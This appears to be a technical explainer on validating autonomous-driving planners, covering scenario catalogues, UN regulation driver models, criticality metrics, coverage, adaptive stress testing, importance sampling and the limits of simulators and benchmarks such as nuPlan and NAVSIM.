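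Simulation can run thousands of cut-ins overnight without hurting anyone. Track tests use real brakes and tyres, but a crew has to set up every run and use dummies in place of people. Public roads have real traffic, but testers can't make another driver cut in at exactly 20 metres. Engineers therefore tend to run most scenarios in simulation and repeat a few on a track to see whether the results agree.

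ISO 34502 covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. Its general sequence should work in cities too, but it offers little direct guidance on left turns in dense traffic, where learned planners have some of their worst failures. Japan's car manufacturers have their own scenario-based process, described in JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*.

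### Scenarios from experts and from recordings

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, divide the ways of finding difficult scenarios into knowledge-driven and data-driven methods.

Experts can think of situations that nobody has recorded yet. For example, they could have written tests for e-scooters before any appeared in traffic data. They can also cover scenarios systematically. Menzel and colleagues describe a hazard analysis for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, in which engineers analysed every possible combination of scenario elements together with functional failures. This was feasible because the vehicle had a very limited job. On a city street, the number of combinations grows too fast, and experts can seldom say how often each one occurs.

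Recorded drives supply realistic parameter values and frequencies. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes a procedure in which engineers record a drive and find concrete scenarios in it. They assign each one to an existing logical scenario if its values fit that scenario's ranges, and otherwise create a new logical scenario. After enough drives, the ranges reflect real traffic. However, ordinary traffic contains few dangerous moments, and the other drivers in the recording were reacting to a human driver.

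Crash data contains many dangerous situations but often lacks exact trajectories, so engineers must reconstruct them. It also reflects problems specific to human drivers, such as drunkenness and distraction. A learned planner may instead hesitate halfway through a junction, which few people do, so a scenario catalogue built from human crashes could omit the planner's most typical mistake. Adding failures from the planner's own simulated and real driving helps fill this gap.

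Some scenarios are rare because of how they combine common conditions. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking together. An expert's list of extreme values would not reliably find such combinations, and neither would a search for unusual single measurements.

### A cut-in, worked through

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s when a car moves into its lane at 14 m/s. The gap shrinks at 6 m/s. The driver, human or automated, reacts after 1.15 seconds and then brakes at 7.6 m/s² until the speeds match. The gap shrinks by

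6 × 1.15 + 6² / (2 × 7.6) = 6.9 + 2.4 = 9.3 metres

A driver with these abilities avoids a collision if the gap was 20 metres at the start, but not if it was 8 metres.

The values come close to those of a driver model in the United Nations regulation. That model allows 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, which makes 1.15 seconds. It brakes at up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², and at up to 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front of the ego vehicle. The example uses the lower value. But the model driver takes a further 0.6 seconds to build up to it, which raises the distance from 9.3 to about 11.0 metres:

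| Gap at the start | Full braking at once | Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Avoided with 10.7 m left | Avoided with 9.0 m left |
| 10 m | Avoided with 0.7 m left | Collision at 3.8 m/s |
| 8 m | Collision at 4.4 m/s | Collision at 5.8 m/s |

At 10 metres, a detail of how the brakes respond decides whether the planner had a fair chance.

The moment at which the tester measures the gap also matters. The driver model starts its clock when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, which may be before the car crosses the line. Another rule in the same regulation measures the gap later, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. At that moment the system must avoid a collision if

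time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed. At 6 m/s the limit is 0.85 seconds, or a gap of 5.1 metres. This looks far stricter than 11.0 metres, but the rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. During that time the gap shrinks by 4.3 metres, so 5.1 metres at the line corresponds to at least 9.4 metres when the movement became visible. A report that a planner passed "at 8 metres" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states when the tester measured the gap.

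### A competent driver as the pass mark

No car can avoid every collision, so every planner would fail a test that required zero collisions. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" driver would have avoided it. In the example, a planner fails if it crashes from 20 metres but not if it crashes from 8 metres. According to the regulation, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that the simulated driver can't.

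The regulation also includes a second driver model, which anticipates risk and brakes in proportion to it. In the cut-in above, with a gap of 20 metres, it would react after 0.75 seconds and brake at only 4 m/s², and the gap would shrink by 9.9 metres. Both models avoid the crash, but only the first needs an emergency stop. A criterion that counts only collisions would rate them equally, even though the harder braking affects the driver behind more. In both cases, the ego vehicle still has to drop back to restore the regulation's following distance, which is 20.8 metres for a car at 50 km/h.

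It is uncertain how well either model represents real drivers. When researchers applied both models to 38 cut-in near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving, the models performed rather differently from the actual drivers. Both models also respond only by braking, though a person might steer away. Other researchers have since added an evasive lane change to one of them. These values come from the text that took effect in January 2023, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a later supplement as adopted. The minimum distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety offer another way to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

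Waymo compares its driving system with a model of a human driver in what it calls collision avoidance testing. The company collects situations in which another road user suddenly creates a conflict, drawing on human crash data, its own driving and expert knowledge, and runs them in simulation. The model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Waymo compares both the number of collisions and the risk of serious injury. In related work on reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo reported in 2022 that the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and its own system avoided 75%. Waymo designed the benchmark and ran the tests itself.

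Another road user creates the conflict in Waymo's tests and in the regulation's three critical scenarios: a cut-in, a car ahead that leaves the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead that brakes. A learned planner can also create a conflict itself, for example by turning left into oncoming traffic, and tests of emergency reactions can miss this kind of failure.

A test of a turn across oncoming traffic needs a criterion for when to go. Suppose, using invented values, that the turn takes 4 seconds and oncoming cars drive at 14 m/s. They cover 56 metres in that time, so a careful driver who allows a one-second margin would wait for a gap of at least 70 metres. The tester can then fail a planner that starts into a 50-metre gap, even if the oncoming driver brakes and there is no collision. The test also needs a limit on waiting, because a planner that never turned would otherwise pass. Such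 criteria are less settled than those for motorways. A 2026 proposal sets reference benchmarks for two classes of oncoming-traffic scenario, to define when a reasonably behaving system should avoid the collision.

### Measuring how close it came

A planner that misses another car by 10 centimetres passes a collision test, as does one that misses it by 10 metres. Testers therefore also use criticality metrics, which measure how close a situation came to a crash.

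Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is the time until impact if neither car changes speed. In the cut-in, it is 3.3 seconds at a gap of 20 metres and 1.3 seconds at 8 metres. In the United Nations regulation's first driver model, a cut-in counts as dangerous when the time to collision is below 2 seconds, which here means a gap under 12 metres. If the model driver began to respond only at that point, it would avoid the other car by about a metre.

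In dense traffic, time to collision can miss danger. Two cars driving at 14 m/s, 4 metres apart, have an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind takes a second to react, the gap is gone by the time the second driver brakes. The metric can also raise a false alarm in a slow queue. A car closing a 2-metre gap at 1 m/s has a time to collision of 2 seconds, but needs only 10 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s².

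Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. For the two cars 4 metres apart it is 0.29 seconds, which correctly indicates danger. But headway ignores the speed of the car ahead. A 20-metre gap at 20 m/s gives a headway of 1 second whether the other car is travelling at 20 m/s or stopped, and in the second case a crash is almost certain.

Both metrics assume that one vehicle follows another, so neither works for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a car crossing the junction. They also consider only one pair of road users at a time. A merging car may have acceptable gaps ahead and behind, yet be unable to brake for the car in front without being hit by the one behind.

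### Coverage

If a logical cut-in scenario has six parameters and testers try every combination of ten values for each, they must run a million concrete scenarios. At 15 seconds each, these add up to 174 days of simulated driving, and a catalogue for city driving needs many logical scenarios.

The simplest way to cut the number of test scenarios is to draw them at random. This gives an unbiased sample of the whole range, but it can easily miss rare failures. If the planner fails in one scenario in a thousand, 1,000 random draws have a 37% chance of including no failure.

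Pairwise testing chooses scenarios so that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Six parameters with ten values each form 15 pairs with 100 combinations per pair, or 1,500 in total. Each test covers 15 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 100 tests, and a practical suite needs somewhat more. Such a suite should find a failure that depends on two values, such as a small gap and a high closing speed. It may miss failures that depend on three or more, such as the rainy curve with dense traffic and sudden braking, which depends on four. There are 20,000 three-way combinations and each test covers 20, so a suite of 130 tests covers at most 13% of them.

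Testers can also concentrate on values near the point where the outcome should change. In the worked cut-in example, the model driver's limit lies between gaps of 10.5 and 11.5 metres, so testing those two gaps is more informative than testing gaps of 30 and 40 metres. A grid in steps of 5 metres would have no test between 10 and 15 metres.

Weighting by exposure means counting each scenario according to how often it occurs on the road. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 99% of cut-ins leave plenty of room and the planner never fails in them, while the other 1% are tight and it fails in a tenth of them. A suite with equal numbers of both kinds shows a failure rate of 5%. The weighted rate is 0.1%, which is the better estimate of the risk per cut-in. But a suite that matched the road's proportions would use 99% of its tests on cases that the planner handles well, so it makes sense to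 test the tight cut-ins heavily and apply the weights afterwards.

None of these methods shows when to stop testing. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that choosing boundary values and combinations produces tests systematically but does not meaningfully measure coverage. A claim of "95% coverage" is relative to a list that people wrote, using ranges and step sizes they chose.

### Learned planners and near copies

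Researchers already use scenario-based tests for learned planners, though they often call them benchmarks. Atasever and colleagues, for example, break down scores by scenario type, and each planner's scores vary widely, which a single average can hide. The 2026 tests of Diffusion Planner, in which a vehicle ahead brakes, are closer to the regulation's approach because they include only dangers that the ego vehicle can still avoid. The planner's collisions in those tests were therefore preventable.

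Scenario-based testing assumes that a result at one point in the parameter range also applies to nearby points. This assumption fits hand-written planners better than learned ones. If a simple braking rule copes with a gap of 12 metres, it should also cope with 15 metres, all else being equal. The same can't be assumed of a learned planner. If it gives "brake" a probability of 0.51 and "keep going" 0.49, a very small change in the scene can reverse its choice.

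Few studies have directly measured this effect on planners, but related networks can be very sensitive. For example, one motion predictor's error more than doubled after Guo and colleagues shifted a single frame. Some planners also generate trajectories from random noise, so the same concrete scenario can end differently on a second run. If such a planner crashes in 5% of runs, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

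Testers can respond by running slight variations of each concrete scenario. They might run 50 versions of the cut-in, varying the gap by up to half a metre and the speeds by up to half a metre per second, and record the share that fail. Even one failure is a warning that testers would miss if they ran the scenario once and it passed. However, this method takes 50 times as many runs, which makes the coverage problem worse.

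### Tuning to the catalogue

Once developers know which scenarios a planner fails, they can retrain it until it passes. The pass rate rises whether the planner has learned to handle the situation or only those instances, and results from a fixed catalogue don't show which. To find out, testers can keep part of the catalogue secret from developers and, after each retraining, draw new concrete scenarios from the same logical scenario.

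Learned planners scored much lower on Hallgarten and colleagues' modified scenes than on Val14. This kind of overfitting could explain the drop, but some of the modified scenes were plainly unfamiliar, which could also have lowered the scores.

Testing new instances of known scenarios does not cover situations missing from the catalogue. Menzel and colleagues believe that a complete set of requirements for highly automated driving is impossible, and without one the catalogue cannot be complete either. A perfect score on 500 logical scenarios is weak evidence that a planner can handle another scenario with a different kind of conflict.

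A proposed third-party assessment has two parts. A "driver licensing test" checks how the car reacts in controlled scenarios, and a "driving intelligence test" puts it in naturalistic traffic and estimates how often safety-critical events occur. Its developers tried both parts on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and in physical tests. The second part can reveal conflicts missing from scenario catalogues, including those the car creates, but only if the simulated traffic produces them and the test runs long enough for rare conflicts to appear.

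## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A scenario catalogue tests a planner in scenarios chosen in advance. A search uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next one, so it usually reaches a collision sooner. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in real traffic. Failure probability estimation measures how often failures of every kind occur.

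Let x be everything that the other road users do during a run, p(x) the probability of that behaviour, and F the set of behaviours that make the planner fail. The tasks are then:

- falsification: find any x in F
- most-likely failure analysis: find the x in F with the largest p(x)
- failure probability estimation: compute P_fail = Σ p(x), summed over all x in F

The most likely failure may account for very little of the risk. Suppose a planner has a one in a million probability of failing in one particular cut-in, and a one in ten million probability of failing in each of 1,000 different left turns. The cut-in is the most likely single failure, but the left turns together cause 100 times as many failures.

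*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) takes advantage of the overlap between the tasks. It argues that a method that estimates the failure probability can also do the other two, because it has to find where the failures are. The reverse isn't true, since finding one collision shows only that P_fail is above zero.

Methods for finding failures and estimating how often they occur treat the planner as a black box, running it without analysing its internals. Kochenderfer and colleagues cover these methods as sampling-based failure analysis, separately from formal methods. A formal proof could rule out failures, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions of parameters generally too large to verify formally.

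### Optimising a scenario

A pass or fail result gives a search too little guidance, so optimisation methods use a cost that falls as a run becomes more dangerous. A common choice is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the run. Testers can also compute the cost from a formal safety rule. For example, if the rule is "always stay more than 1 metre away" and the smallest distance was 1.2 metres, the cost is 0.2. A negative cost means the planner broke the rule.

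An evolutionary search for a dangerous cut-in might start with 50 random combinations of gap and speed. It runs them all, keeps the ten with the least clearance between vehicles, changes their values slightly to make 50 new scenarios, and repeats. It can settle on a near miss that no small change can turn into a crash. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a scenario with more clearance, with probability exp(−β × increase in clearance). With β = 2 per metre, it accepts 37% of changes that add half a metre of clearance.

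In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to test Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. From the planner's code, they extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning at traffic lights, and combined them with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. The search looked for collisions, cars that got stuck and trips that failed. In 20,635 tests, it found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers reduced to 156 distinct cases and then to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the problems disappeared.

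The 520 failures are 2.5% of the tests, but this isn't a failure rate for the road, because the search was designed to move towards dangerous scenarios. Apollo's planner is also structured code, whereas a learned planner has no comparable list of situations and code branches. Testers could use the same kind of search on a learned planner but would need another way to measure coverage.

Optimisation becomes difficult when other road users can change their behaviour throughout a run. A car whose acceleration can change ten times a second for 15 seconds adds 150 variables to the search, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run.

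### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing avoids choosing all these numbers at once. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the other road users and chooses their next movement from the current situation. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The adversary receives

- log p(x_t | s_t) at each step, where x_t is the movement it chose and s_t the situation
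- 0 when the system fails
- −λ if the run ends without a failure

The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of movements, so among the runs that end in failure, the adversary gets the highest reward for the most probable one.

Suppose two three-step sequences both end in a collision. In one, the car ahead makes a violent movement with probability 0.001 and then two ordinary ones with probability 0.5 each, for a total reward of −8.3. In the other, it makes three mildly unusual movements with probability 0.1 each, for a reward of −6.9. The second sequence is four times as likely, so the adversary learns to produce it. The penalty λ also has to exceed 4.8, because an uneventful run of three ordinary movements has a reward of −2.1 − λ, and with a smaller penalty the adversary would get a higher reward by causing no crash.

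*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by searching a tree of possible movements, and it found them more efficiently.

Adaptive stress testing has two common problems. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that it tends to produce crashes that the car couldn't have avoided, and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward led to a wider range of failures. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) likewise criticises reinforcement-learning searches for exploiting known failures too much and covering the rest of the search space poorly. Even a large number of collisions from such a search may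 therefore all have the same cause.

Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that don't occur in another. This could be useful after retraining, when engineers need to know whether the new planner crashes in situations the old one handled.

### Generating adversarial traffic

Search methods can also start from a generative model that has learned how traffic moves. A diffusion model, for example, begins with random trajectories and removes noise from them in small steps until they resemble recorded driving. Testers can guide each step towards a goal, such as another car cutting in at a short gap.

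Generating the attack and the ego vehicle's response together can spoil the test. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* shows this with a motorway cut-in. When the optimiser could also move the attacking car to meet the ego vehicle's safety objective, it pushed that car away and cancelled the attack. When the attacking car was optimised against an ego vehicle that was already responding, it followed the ego vehicle's response, cut in and braked to a standstill.

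The proposed method instead works in stages:

1. It starts with an ordinary scene and changes the attacking car's movement as little as possible until it creates the specified danger. The ego vehicle keeps its original trajectory.
2. It fixes the attacking car's movement and looks for a response by the ego vehicle. The response can use information about the attack only after the attack begins.
3. A program checks the result against the formal description of the scenario and rejects it if any condition fails.

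This method produced valid scenarios at a rate 14 percentage points higher than a method whose objective the researchers had tuned separately for each scenario type. It produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent. The failure rates given earlier, 15% for Diffusion Planner and 58% for Flow Planner, came from scenarios made this way.

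Other researchers have also found that strong results in ordinary traffic don't guarantee strong results under attack. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) tested Diffusion Planner and a modified version on 25 selected nuPlan scenarios in which a vehicle cuts in and then brakes. Both planners caused more collisions, and the one that drove better in normal traffic deteriorated more. So few selected scenarios are weak evidence about which planner is safer overall.

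*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a real vehicle on a closed road in two generated scenarios, 15 times each. The vehicle didn't react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 of 15 runs, and didn't avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates are wide, at roughly 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. These rates apply only once the hazard has occurred, so they don't show how often the vehicle would fail in normal driving.

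### Plausible attacks and avoidable crashes

An unrestricted adversary can always cause a failure by driving straight into the ego vehicle. Testers prevent this by limiting acceleration and turning, penalising improbable movements or violations of traffic law, and keeping changes to recorded scenes small. They can also limit the number of adversarial road users. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) allows at most two at a time. It tests planners in the same nuPlan scenes with normal and adversarial traffic, so a change in score is easier to attribute to the traffic.

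Plausible behaviour can still cause an unavoidable crash. In the cut-in described earlier, even a competent driver would crash if the other car moved in at a gap of 8 metres. A search that minimises distance tends to find such cases because they easily produce collisions. If 70 of the 100 collisions it finds are unavoidable, those 70 give engineers nothing to fix, and retraining on them gives the planner no successful response to learn.

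Testers can filter out unavoidable crashes by running a reference driver through each scenario or by searching for a trajectory that avoids the collision. The search must use only information the planner would have had at the time. Otherwise, it could find a trajectory that brakes before the other car shows any sign of cutting in, and wrongly classify the crash as avoidable.

Filtering out unavoidable crashes is appropriate for finding defects in the planner, but not for estimating its total crash rate. Passengers can be hurt in unavoidable crashes too, so the estimate should include those crashes, preferably as a separate figure.

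### Why random sampling takes so long

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw N runs at random from realistic traffic and count the failures. The expected number of failures is Np, and the estimate has a relative error of

√[(1 − p) / (Np)] ≈ 1 / √(Np)

when failures are rare. For a relative error of 10%, testers need about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At 15 seconds each, they add up to about 48 years of simulated driving. As *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) points out, even the first failure takes about 1/p runs, here a million.

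Runs without any failure also provide evidence about the failure probability p. If p were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in 3 million independent runs would be about 5%, so 3 million clean runs support the claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below one in a million. Corso and colleagues' survey gives a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 1.8 trillion runs for the same claim. It is far too cautious here because it doesn't account for the small variance of rare failures.

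Many published learned planners fail so often that random sampling is enough to estimate their failure rates. Diffusion Planner collided in about 6% of the Val14 scenarios, and at that rate about 1,600 independent runs give an estimate with a relative error of 10%. More efficient methods become necessary as planners approach the low failure rates needed for release.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a general form of the exposure weighting described earlier. Testers replace the realistic distribution p(x) with a proposal distribution q(x) that produces more failures, and correct for the change by multiplying and dividing by q(x):

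P_fail = Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

Here I(x) is 1 if the planner fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). The estimate from N runs is the sum of the failures' weights divided by N.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the planner crashes in a tenth of those. The true crash probability is 0.0001. A tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 1,000 simulated encounters and sees 50 crashes. The raw crash rate of 5% is 500 times too high, but each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

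50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

Its relative error is about 14%. Random sampling would need about 530,000 runs to be as precise.

The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every run would then have a weight of exactly P_fail, so the estimate would have no error. But constructing this proposal requires knowing all the failures and P_fail, so practical methods can only approximate it.

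### When the proposal misses a failure

Now suppose the planner also crashes in 0.02% of encounters in which the car ahead does not brake hard, perhaps by pulling into too small a gap. This adds about 0.0002 to the crash probability, for a true total of 0.0003. The tester doesn't know about this failure and uses the same proposal.

Only about 500 of the 1,000 runs are now ordinary encounters. There is a 90% chance that none of them ends in a crash, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0001, a third of the true value. Its apparent relative error is still about 14%, so the underestimate is hard to detect from that figure. If one ordinary encounter ends in a crash, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.0021, seven times the true value.

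The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a tester normally does the test only once. If the proposal never included ordinary encounters, the estimate would be too low however many runs the tester made, so q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. Even then, a badly chosen proposal can be much worse than random sampling, and Reijsbergen warns in a thesis on rare events that the estimate's variance can be infinite.

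Large weights are a sign that the proposal rarely samples some type of failure, but they appear only after that failure has occurred. Testers can limit the error from a bad proposal by combining its estimate with one from random sampling, but measuring the second type of crash to within 10% would still take about half a million ordinary encounters. This matters for learned planners because many of their failures occur in ordinary traffic, and a proposal built around obvious dangers doesn't make those failures easier to find.

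### Finding a better proposal

Some methods improve the proposal distribution as testing proceeds. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous ones and adjusts the proposal to produce more like them. It repeats this with a stricter definition of danger each round until the selected scenarios are failures.

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of less rare events. Suppose a tenth of runs bring the car within a set distance of another road user, a tenth of those bring it closer still, and so on for six levels, the last of which is a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each level, the method keeps the most dangerous tenth of its runs and makes random variations of them to refill the sample. If the samples were independent, about 5,400 runs per level would give a relative error of 10%, for a total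 of roughly 32,000 runs instead of the 100 million needed with plain random sampling. In practice, the method needs more than 32,000 because the variations resemble one another.

Both methods work best when runs become gradually more dangerous as they approach a failure. If a learned planner's choice switches suddenly from "wait" to "go", a slight change to a harmless-looking scenario may cause a crash, but an early selection step can discard the scenario before that change is tried.

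One advantage of learned planners is that engineers have earlier versions from training, which fail more often and whose failures may resemble those of the final planner. Corso and colleagues describe a method that trains a network on these failures to predict where the final version is likely to fail, then uses the predictions to build the proposal distribution. The method can't find a type of failure that appeared only later in training.

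### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to create the proposal distribution in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They call the main difficulty the "curse of rarity". Most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, so a network trained on all of them learns very little.

One method estimates at each moment whether a crash is possible within a short time, such as one second. It removes the uncritical moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. In one experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test and received a reward for causing a crash. After the method removed 99.3% of the time steps, the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. In one of these crashes, three vehicles closed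 in on the car together, an example of how searching only for crashes may produce unlikely traffic.

To estimate crash rates, Feng and colleagues intervene much less. All vehicles normally follow behaviour learned from recorded driving, but at critical moments the network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre.

Intervening rarely also keeps the variance of the weights low. The weight of a run is the product of p/q over all its steps, and an unchanged step multiplies it by 1. Suppose each changed step multiplies the weight by 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The variance of the final weight is then 3.4 if all 150 steps of a run change, and 0.03 if only three change.

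During training, each crash gives the network a penalty of

(p / q) × (p / q_b)

where q is the proposal that it is learning and q_b is a fixed distribution that generates the training runs. Reducing the average penalty reduces the variance of the final estimate. Feng and colleagues also tried generating the training runs from q itself. The crash rate during training rose, but the resulting test underestimated the true rate. More crashes in a test are therefore not proof of a better estimate.

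They compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Busy German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
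| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The first three settings were simulated. On the test tracks, a real car running the Autoware driving system responded to virtual traffic. In the 400-metre test, the raw crash rate was about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. This is strong evidence that the weighting works in that setting.

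The speed-up counts only tests, not the computation needed to train the network. An error margin of 30% is fairly wide. The experiments varied vehicle movements and road layout but not weather. The estimate can be no better than the model of ordinary traffic it relies on.

For learned planners, it also matters which moments the method classifies as critical. If a planner makes a strange decision at a moment classified as harmless, the surrounding traffic still behaves normally. The estimate counts any resulting crash correctly, but the method does not make such crashes more frequent, which is the same weakness as in the example with two types of crash.

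Researchers have since worked on proposals that adapt to the system or situation. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) chooses disturbances according to the current state and aims to represent the whole range of failures, because falsification tends to converge on a single failure. Adaptation could matter for learned planners, since a proposal designed for one version may miss the failures of the next. However, Feng and colleagues reused their test on a second vehicle model without retraining and still reported a speed-up of about 1,000 times, though two models are too few to show that reuse generally works.

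### Searching within familiar traffic

Many adversarial scenarios contain unusual movements that an OOD detector might flag. To find failures the detector would miss, a search would have to look for dangerous scenarios with novelty scores below the detector's threshold.

*SaFeR* (2026) comes close to this. It uses a traffic model that builds trajectories from short movements, and it chooses adversarial movements only from those to which the model assigns high probability. The resulting trajectories are smooth and physically possible. In one stage of its evaluation, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, so the collision rate in that stage measures how often the other car creates a conflict, not how often a planner fails.

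Choosing likely movements doesn't guarantee that the whole scene is ordinary. If a car has an independent 0.09 probability of braking hard at each step, doing so once is not especially rare, but doing so at ten successive steps has a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. The traffic model may also have been trained on different data from the planner, so a scene that is likely under the traffic model can still fall outside the planner's training distribution.

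A more direct test is to run the planner's own OOD detector on every failure that a search finds. If the detector accepts 150 of 200 avoidable collisions, novelty detection would not prevent those 150. Testers may not need an adversary for current planners, because Diffusion Planner had 68 collisions on Val14 without one. They could draw ordinary scenes of dense traffic at random, record the failures and check how many the detector accepts. Guided searches would become more useful as the planner improves and such failures become rare.

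## How far simulators and benchmarks can be trusted

Testers search simulated traffic for collisions and compute failure rates from the ones they find. Passing a simulated test is evidence about how a planner will behave on the road only if the simulator is realistic in the respects that affect the result.

### What a pass depends on

A simulator's traffic model can determine whether a planner passes a test. In the earlier example of a 4-second left turn, a planner that starts into a 50-metre gap is hit if the oncoming car keeps its speed of 14 m/s. If the simulated driver responds after one second and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the oncoming car covers only 47 metres in the 4 seconds, and the planner passes with the same decision.

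Vehicle dynamics can also change the result. The tests in *nuPlan-R* move the ego vehicle with a kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip. From 14 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12 metres, but on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² it needs 25. In a simulator that always assumes dry-road grip, the planner would pass in both conditions. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* describes a more careful approach, in which a network learns to imitate the response of the researchers' test car.

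Planners tested in nuPlan usually receive an exact list of surrounding objects, so a pass does not show how a planner would behave if the cameras missed a pedestrian. This is acceptable for testing a planner alone, as long as a separate test covers how it responds to errors in the list.

According to *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026), simulations usually model the vehicle under test in high detail and other road users more simply. In dense traffic, a planner's test results are most sensitive to the behavior of other road users, which these simulations model least realistically.

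### Why open-loop scores mislead

An open-loop test can't show what happens after the planner's first error, and safe plans score lower if they differ from the human driver's. In 2023, researchers demonstrated the problem on nuPlan with two planners they had built. PDM-Open is a small network that receives the ego vehicle's state and the centre line of its route but no information about other road users. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that simulates 15 versions of lane following and executes the best one. PDM-Closed won that year's nuPlan challenge.

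Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, list scores for both, along with PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned forecast to PDM-Closed:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 |

The learned forecast doubled the open-loop score but did not change the closed-loop score. Hagedorn and colleagues list both scores for ten planners, and the correlation between them is −0.34. Ten planners are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these results don't support using open-loop scores as a substitute for closed-loop scores.

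NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, is a compromise. The planner receives real sensor data and plans once. The simulator then executes the plan for 4 seconds while other traffic replays the recording, and computes

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.92, while a plan that leaves the road scores zero. Distance from the human's path doesn't affect the score, which removes the penalty for harmless differences. But the planner never has to respond to the consequences of its own plan, so the test doesn't measure compounding error.

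Bench2Drive, from the same year, runs closed-loop tests in CARLA. Its routes are short and each contains one scenario, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

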